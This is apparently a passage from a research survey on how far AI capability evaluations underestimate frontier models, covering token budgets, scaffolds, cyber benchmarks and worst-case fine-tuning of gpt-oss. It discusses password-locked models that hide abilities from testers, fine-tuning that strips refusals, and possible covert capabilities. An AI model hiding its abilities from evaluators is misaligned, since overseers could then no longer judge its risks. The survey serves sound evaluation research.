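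Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied how reinforcement learning on one subject affected performance on others. Performance on math, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program would do improved substantially only with training on those same tasks. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning reveals existing skills in subjects that are common in pretraining and teaches new skills in the others.

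The first half of this inference is stronger than the second. Training on unrelated problems can't easily teach a subject, so improvement in that subject suggests that the skill was already present. But a skill that improves only after training on examples of it may also have been present already, as it was in the selectively locked model from the UK AI Security Institute's game.

The main experiments in these five studies used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so it remains open what longer training does for the strongest models. Based on these studies, evaluators can reveal an ability through many attempts, without any training, if the original model succeeds even rarely. If it never succeeds, training may still produce the ability, even after a round of standard reinforcement learning has failed to do so.

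### Why the difference matters for misuse

Someone worried about misuse might not care whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because if a hundred examples and an afternoon of computing can make a model dangerous, it is dangerous either way. This is a good reason to report, in both cases, how many examples and how much computing and expertise the elicitation took.

But the explanation helps predict how much data and computing will be needed. Donoway and colleagues argue that a hidden ability may take very little of either to bring out, while the barrier to teaching a missing one is higher and more predictable. The filtered models fit this argument. They largely resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed documents, while earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred training steps. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two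 high-end processors, so the difficulty was how little it achieved. No defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

The source of the help matters too. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that relies on a search tool for dangerous information probably adds little risk, because people can use the tool directly. The difference between revealing and teaching an ability matters even more for harm that a model might cause on its own. If testers had to teach the model an ability, the deployed model didn't have it, though it might acquire it through later training.

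### Opposite errors

Extraction researchers and safety testers worry about different mistakes. Cooper and colleagues write that researchers in their field would rather miss some memorized text than claim memorization where there is none. Their test limits false claims but leaves the number of missed passages unknown. This tradeoff makes sense in a copyright case, where a claim of copying needs solid evidence.

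Safety testers have more to fear from missing a dangerous ability than from wrongly reporting one. O'Brien and colleagues give examples of developers acting before they had proof. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Neither company would have had grounds to act under the extraction researchers' standard of evidence.

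Safety testers could reverse the conformal test to check whether a model lacks an ability. Their controls would be models that have the ability but hide it, such as password-locked models. Suppose they put 19 of these through the full elicitation procedure and note the lowest score. If a new model also had the ability and resembled the controls, it would score below all 19 only 1 time in 20, so a score that low would support the claim that it lacks the ability. This again depends on how well the controls match the new model. If the new model hides its ability better than they do, the risk of missing it could be much higher than 1 in 20.

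Matched controls that lack the ability help safety testers explain a high score, but they don't justify dismissing it. If an ordinary model and an otherwise identical one trained on filtered data both reach 70 percent after the same small amount of additional training, the test hasn't revealed stored knowledge, but it has shown that an attacker could get 70 percent from either model.

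## How large the gaps are in evaluations of frontier models

When evaluators test a frontier model with an ordinary setup and again with a better one, the difference between the two scores is a minimum for the elicitation gap. They can't measure the whole gap because they don't know the best score the model could reach. In published tests, the difference has ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to most of the score reached with the better setup.

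### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

Many evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens and accept only one answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these limits affect results. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the team works. Together, the seven benchmarks cover 12 models.

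The researchers made three simple changes to the usual setup. They let each run use 5 million to 30 million tokens, including everything the model read and wrote. When the text grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, though a run ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same one. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it learned only that the program had saved its answer. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

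The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the tested one. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. TerminalBench tests work on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, a medical test with its own point scale:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Models still improving at the limit |
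|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | Mostly the newer ones |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | Two with feedback, one without |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the tested budget was only 37 percent larger than the largest usual one. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the 12 points on FrontierMath. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, and found that performance on the two software benchmarks was about 25 percent higher with the larger budget. An elicitation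 gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the starting budget.

The FrontierMath result is imprecise. It comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain was less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

The table also leaves out much of the benefit of submitting more than one answer, because the scores at the usual budget already include it. Success rose from the first submission to the best result by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 17.3 on HLE, and 6.4 on FrontierMath, the smallest increase. A standard test that accepts only one answer would also miss these gains.

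Some of this improvement would be hard to use in practice. When the researchers scored only a run's first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On HLE, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. That feedback came from the answer key, which someone with an unsolved scientific question doesn't have. Such feedback is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works.

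### Tens of millions of tokens for one attack

The cybersecurity results are especially important because the tasks are closer to a real danger. One of AISI's tests has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. All ten models that took it were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its success rate rose by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

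The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers this test and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, reports no plateau for seven models released by February 2026.

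AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes success rates as rising roughly logarithmically with the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, an increase of about 5 points per doubling. Around 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

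These budgets are large for an evaluation but small for a serious attacker. A run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but evaluators have to repeat such runs across many tasks, which makes testing expensive. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 20 runs cost $10 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $200. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the task, and also when the budget is so large that failed runs continue for too long, so evaluators can look for the budget in between that gives the lowest cost per success.

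A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation. A model with a fixed budget will therefore tend to run out of tokens and fail on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

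A limited token budget can distort estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80 percent horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in this set takes AISI's human experts 12 hours, so the higher estimate is an extrapolation. The larger budget also made the trend in estimated time horizons over the past year about 60 percent steeper. Two recent models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so evaluators would need harder tasks to find out how much a larger budget helps them.

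### Newer models gain from longer runs, not from more restarts

Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets than older ones. On the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, their scores rose faster with each tenfold increase in tokens. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently on tasks they could solve. The pattern was weak or absent on the other benchmarks, and AISI notes that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10 to 30 percent of individual tasks.

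In the Pythia experiments, the extraction gap in percentage points also grew with model size. That gap was measured with separate attempts that each started from the beginning, so the effect may not be the same. McFadyen and colleagues also tested separate attempts by dividing the same total budget among ten shorter runs. On HLE, this raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once from 41.7 to 60.6 percent. But the benefit was smaller in newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

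Newer models' extra gains therefore seem to come from working longer on a single attempt, where they can build on earlier steps and correct mistakes, which reciting a memorized passage does not allow. The comparison covers only six models per benchmark, and models that already succeed on the first attempt have less to gain from more attempts. Still, an evaluator who followed extraction research by making many short attempts could underestimate the newest models most.

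### How much scaffolding and post-training add

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure how elicitation affects agents two years before these experiments. METR (2024) gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a web server, fixing a faulty computer system and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the base model completed about 5 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30 percent, a gain about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold.

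METR then tried to improve the agent further by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and having the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two popular agent programs of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold can also lower a score.

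The result suggests that it is hard to improve an agent much once its developer has trained it well. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. METR had also spent only a day or two on the base model, so a better effort might have narrowed the gap between that model and the post-trained ones. Post-training improved performance on agent tasks, but it made memorized text harder to extract.

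METR (2024) also published guidelines for capability elicitation, which recommend sorting a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals, software bugs and answers submitted without checking are "spurious" failures, because a small fix would work on almost any task. Evaluators should correct these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept is a "real" failure. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but accept any that remain in the final test. Other failures involve tradeoffs, because a fix for one task may cause failures on another. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

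The guidelines also call for a safety margin to allow for improvements that the developer or an attacker might make after the test. They ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to prove them wrong. METR also suggested checking the procedure on a password-locked model. It described these recommendations at the time as informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

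Scaffolds seem to make less difference for some recent models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own general scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their models. Across repeated resamples of the results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold with Opus 4.5 about half the time (50.7 percent), and Codex did so with GPT-5 only 14.5 percent of the time. Increasing the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

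These were mostly software tasks, and the result may not hold for hacking, where AISI found that larger budgets kept helping. The products are also designed for people who check on the agent as it works, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more when there was no user to reply. Some changes to the scaffold or the prompt might still have raised the scores.

### Training an open model for the worst case

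Because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match at the time.

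The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an environment with security tools.

The fine-tuned model scored substantially higher than the released model on several biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, so its score didn't measure what it knew. The fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent on the same questions. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that skill.

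Fine-tuning barely improved hacking because the original model never refused the hacking tasks, which left no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress on only 4 percent of tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. None of the models solved any of the larger simulated attacks without hints. Other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added at most four percentage points.

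By extending a curve fitted to their results, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges at least once in 367 attempts. They thought 367 attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold. The researchers compared it with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned, a difference that would have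 made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

The study is weaker as an upper bound on what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and more pretraining on biology might have helped. They had some evidence against the last possibility, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which performed about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, had seen about twice as much biology-related text but did no better on the biology tests. But OpenAI can't take the weights back, so people can keep improving their methods on gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

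### What developers do before a release

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now tests models with their refusals removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes tests of a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training. This version planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign, doing better than Opus 5 but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also tested in a helpful-only version. Comparing helpful-only versions keeps a difference in willingness from being mistaken for a difference in ability.

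Anthropic still relies partly on failures to judge what a model can't do. It concluded that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This reasoning is sound only if better elicitation wouldn't have removed those weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but warns that poor elicitation may have affected one of the automated tests. It also notes that the decision depended heavily on the judgment of a few experts.

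METR recommended a margin that adds an allowance to the measured capability. The "temporarily wider safety margin" for hacking in Anthropic's system card instead applies to the filters that guard against attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic set these filters more cautiously, so they also block more harmless requests. The more cautious filters can reduce the harm from a capability that testers underestimated, but they don't make the estimate more accurate.

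OpenAI's gpt-oss study used the widest range of methods among these examples, including fine-tuning, browsing and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations relied partly on milestones and expert help, both of which can underestimate what agents can do.

Outside evaluators often have too little time to measure the gap themselves. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess its ability to do AI research. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Two months later, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based that judgment mainly on one test, a low-budget version of a public AI research competition, and again on information from Anthropic. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also drew on OpenAI's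 statements about elicitation. If a developer underestimates its own model, an outside evaluator who relies on the developer's information may do the same.

### Old models in academic papers

Policymakers who rely on academic research may see a larger shortfall, because many papers test outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the gap of about 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year.

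The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text stated when the testing took place, and the researchers had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This could mean that the estimated dates inflated the gap, or that authors careful enough to give a date also tend to use newer models.

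Papers often left out how the model was set up. Only 21.2 percent of full-text articles about reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. Yet just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who learns that "AI" failed a medical test may not know that the researchers used a small, old model without reasoning or tools.

Several modest handicaps can combine into a large loss. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a test falls short in nine independent ways, each of which preserves 90 percent of the model's performance, and together they leave 39 percent. Real handicaps overlap, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger. The audit also doesn't show that any particular result would change with a better model. It measures the distance between models, which is different from an elicitation gap in one model, and it wasn't limited to dangerous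 capabilities.

### What sets these gaps apart from extraction gaps

An extraction gap concerns only text stored in the model's weights, while tools and feedback can add information that was never there. When gpt-oss answered more biology questions with a browser, some of the information may have come from the web. When a model was told that its answer to an HLE question was wrong, this feedback from the answer key helped it decide what to try next. An estimate of misuse risk should include both kinds of help if attackers would have them, but the resulting gain doesn't show how much ability the model had stored.

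Long tasks can also turn a small improvement at each step into a large gap in completion rates. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish about 19 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent if its chance per step is 99 percent. But an agent, unlike a model reciting an exact passage, may notice an error and try again, so its chance of success depends on whether the test leaves enough budget for recovery.

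Grading errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher later rescored them. In AISI's experiments, a small AI model graded the answers on HLE and HealthBench, and repeated submissions gave it more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked that unreliable grading did not explain the gains from ten separate attempts on these benchmarks.

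Evaluators also have no reference text that shows a model's true limit, and even a score that has stopped rising may be below it. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget, and one long run gave a good answer to about 50 percent of the questions on average. Ten shorter runs with the same total budget gave at least one good answer to 78 percent. Fine-tuning can also fall short of the limit. Redwood Research points out that a model may do best with strategies unlike those in human demonstrations, or may need more examples than the testers have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation of its assessment that they may be stronger than the company believes.
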